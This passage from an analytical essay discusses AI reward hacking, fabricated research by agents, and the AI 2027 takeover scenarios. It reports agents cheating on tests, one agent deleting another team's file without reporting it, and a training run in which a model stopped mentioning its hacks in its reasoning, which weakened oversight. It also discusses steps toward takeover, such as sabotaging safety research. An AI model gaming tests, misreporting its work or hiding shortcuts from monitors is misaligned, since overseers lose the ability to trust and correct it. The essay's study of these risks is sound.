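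The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models also did better than their rivals in tests of reward hacking. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using and finished without reporting it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

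These figures compare companies at one moment, so they don't show that any company's models have improved. The large differences between companies suggest that a high rate of cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model. The figures also can't show what a model would do if it recognised the test. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 recognises tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a test that depends less on the agent's own account. An overseer has the agent run an experiment, erases its memory, and gives it the same experiment again with a different explanation of its purpose. If the two results differ, at least one of them is suspect. This would expose an agent that makes up a new number each time, but not a script like the one behind BiCA's success rate, which would give roughly the same answer every time.

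### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which an apparent improvement was misleading. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning, so the model was rewarded less when that reasoning openly discussed a shortcut, whether or not its final answer took one.

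Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

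A developer who searched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse. Suppose the model began with 1,000 hacks and the number grew by 26%, as the signs in its solutions did. The unmentioned hacks would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459. The openly mentioned ones would fall by only 10%, from 888 to about 801, so the 61% fall in wording would greatly exaggerate even the decline in open cheating.

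In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the decline. This doesn't show that the model decided to hide its hacks. Training makes penalized text less likely, so a model can stop mentioning a shortcut without planning to conceal it. Either way, an overseer who reads the reasoning is less likely to find out about the hacks.

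The run concerned shortcuts in general, not research papers, and a single small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. But it does show that training can produce the pattern OpenBrain feared. Google could recognise the pattern because it also measured signs of hacking in the solutions, which did not depend on what the model wrote about itself. Comparing a research agent's paper with its code and data provides the same kind of check.

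Auditors often find fabrication because the agent admits it, for example in a comment that the data are synthetic. If developers penalized such remarks in training instead of the undisclosed use of synthetic data, research agents might learn to leave the remarks out. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Current evidence on readable reasoning also bears directly on *AI 2027*. In that scenario, Agent-3 thinks in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the models that automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be more optimistic. They also warn that companies might train the English reasoning to look nice, with much the same result as neuralese. In InnovationEval, Claude Fable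 5's reasoning still revealed that it was fishing for better checkpoints. Google's accident shows that developers could lose this advantage without meaning to.

They might also not notice the loss straight away. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

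Better measurements of training may help separate the two explanations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Its developers say that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion of such changes. Both scenarios rely on arguments of this kind, explaining why training should favour dishonesty without measuring how strongly it does so.

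### Criticism of the scenarios

In *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports, Part 3*, one of several posts making that accusation, Oscar Davies discusses *AI 2027*'s forecast that Agent-2 will be almost as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments. In a study cited near that forecast, experts judged research ideas from people and from an AI system without knowing which were which. They found the system's ideas more novel but less feasible. The study did not test whether any of the ideas would work. Only 200 of the system's 4,000 ideas were not duplicates, and the system couldn't reliably pick out the best ones.

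Davies is right that this study doesn't show that AI systems can carry out research. But the disputed sentence is a prediction about a fictional model in 2027, and a study of present abilities can inform a prediction without proving it. Since the study, ScientistTwo has improved on most of the published methods it was tested against, so the study is weak evidence of what current systems can't do.

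Two other posts, both by Davies, make similar complaints. *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports* disputes the evidence that an early form of self-improvement already works on easily checked tasks. *Mistakes in AI 2027 Part 2* disputes the claim that a model could learn to reason about its Spec, because Davies sees no evidence in the cited article that AI can reason at all. When Davies posted *The AI 2027 report is not backed up by evidence* on the forum LessWrong, readers voted it down to −17. One replied that Davies was missing background knowledge that the forum takes for granted, which explains the poor reception but doesn't answer the complaint about the sources.

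These criticisms are about what AI will be able to do. They mostly don't apply to the passages on p-hacking and invented data, which later studies have supplied evidence for.

A broader objection is that a detailed forecast can look more scientific than it is. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the predictive models in *AI 2027* to "policy-based evidence making", in which politicians adjust a model until it supports what they already wanted. The post advises non-specialists to be very sceptical of predictive models without academic consensus.

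Kokotajlo and colleagues have answered some criticism of their dates in notes added to the scenario. They say 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that matches people in every area, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median for a superhuman programmer 1.5 years later, and in December they replaced a graph they had generated incorrectly. They also defend writing a concrete story despite great uncertainty, arguing that vague claims are hard to check afterwards. A later date would not affect the argument that rewarding impressive research encourages dishonesty.

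Other sceptics object to the language. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls talk of rogue agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, though the article also covers researchers' growing concern about real incidents. Words such as "lying" carry the same risk when the evidence is a wrong number in a table. In their takeover scenarios, Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that they may be anthropomorphizing when they describe what Agent-4 likes, and Cotra puts "motivated" in quotation marks. Both arguments assume that the model chooses its actions for their effect on its overseers, which doesn't require it to have feelings. A mismatch between a paper and its code can't establish that the model chooses its actions this way.

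Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that the theory seems to fit any result. If an agent fabricates data, that supports the idea that training rewards appearances, but if it stops, it may just be hiding the fabrication better. Cotra accepts that people on both sides could cite the same evidence for years and draw opposite conclusions. The objection is weaker where someone can measure behaviour without relying on the agent's account, as Google did, but it remains strong for claims about what a model would do in situations nobody can test.

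### From approval-seeking to takeover

The documented cases support the first step in both scenarios, in which agents sometimes misreport research to look more successful. Several more steps have to follow before anyone loses control, and there is much less evidence about those.

For these scenarios to happen, people first have to lose the ability to check the agents' work. For now, AI auditors with access to the code and logs can catch much of what reviewers miss. OpenBrain also relies on an AI auditor, so the most important question is whether a weaker model can reliably check a stronger one. Most of the audits described so far don't answer this, because the agents and auditors had roughly similar ability.

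In the scenario, OpenBrain then has to entrust the safety of its next model to an agent whose work it can't verify. By June 2027, OpenBrain's research is running at ten times its normal speed, and its staff can barely follow the work. Google described a very different situation in its October 2026 safety report, which found that AI was automating some parts of its AI research, but that people remained involved and the process as a whole hadn't sped up significantly. That finding doesn't cover other companies.

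The next step is from wanting approval to having lasting aims that conflict with the developer's. Studies of fabricated papers can't show this, because an agent that wants a good score and an agent that wants power might write the same false sentence. Other experiments are more relevant. InternetUA describes research published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misaligned behaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the same warning in its headline. If small-scale cheating does lead to more serious misalignment, fabricated research could be an early symptom of it. That is still far from Agent-4, which keeps the same hidden aims across many tasks and coordinates with its copies to pursue them.

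None of the research-agent studies tests whether an agent would sabotage safety research to protect itself, build a successor loyal to itself, or succeed in taking control from people trying to stop it. Confirming that agents falsify results therefore changes the overall probability of a takeover less than it might seem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that research agents would falsify results for approval, and a 4% chance that this would lead to a takeover if it happened. They would put the chance of a takeover by this route at 2%, and learning that agents do falsify results would raise it to 4%. If they gave the later steps a 60% chance instead, the same evidence would raise their estimate from 30% to 60%. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate why two people can agree on the evidence of fabrication but disagree about how likely a takeover is.

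Cotra doubts that any experiment could settle the disagreement completely. Developers can test whether a model cheats when it believes nobody is watching, but they can't safely test whether it would take a real opportunity to overthrow human control.
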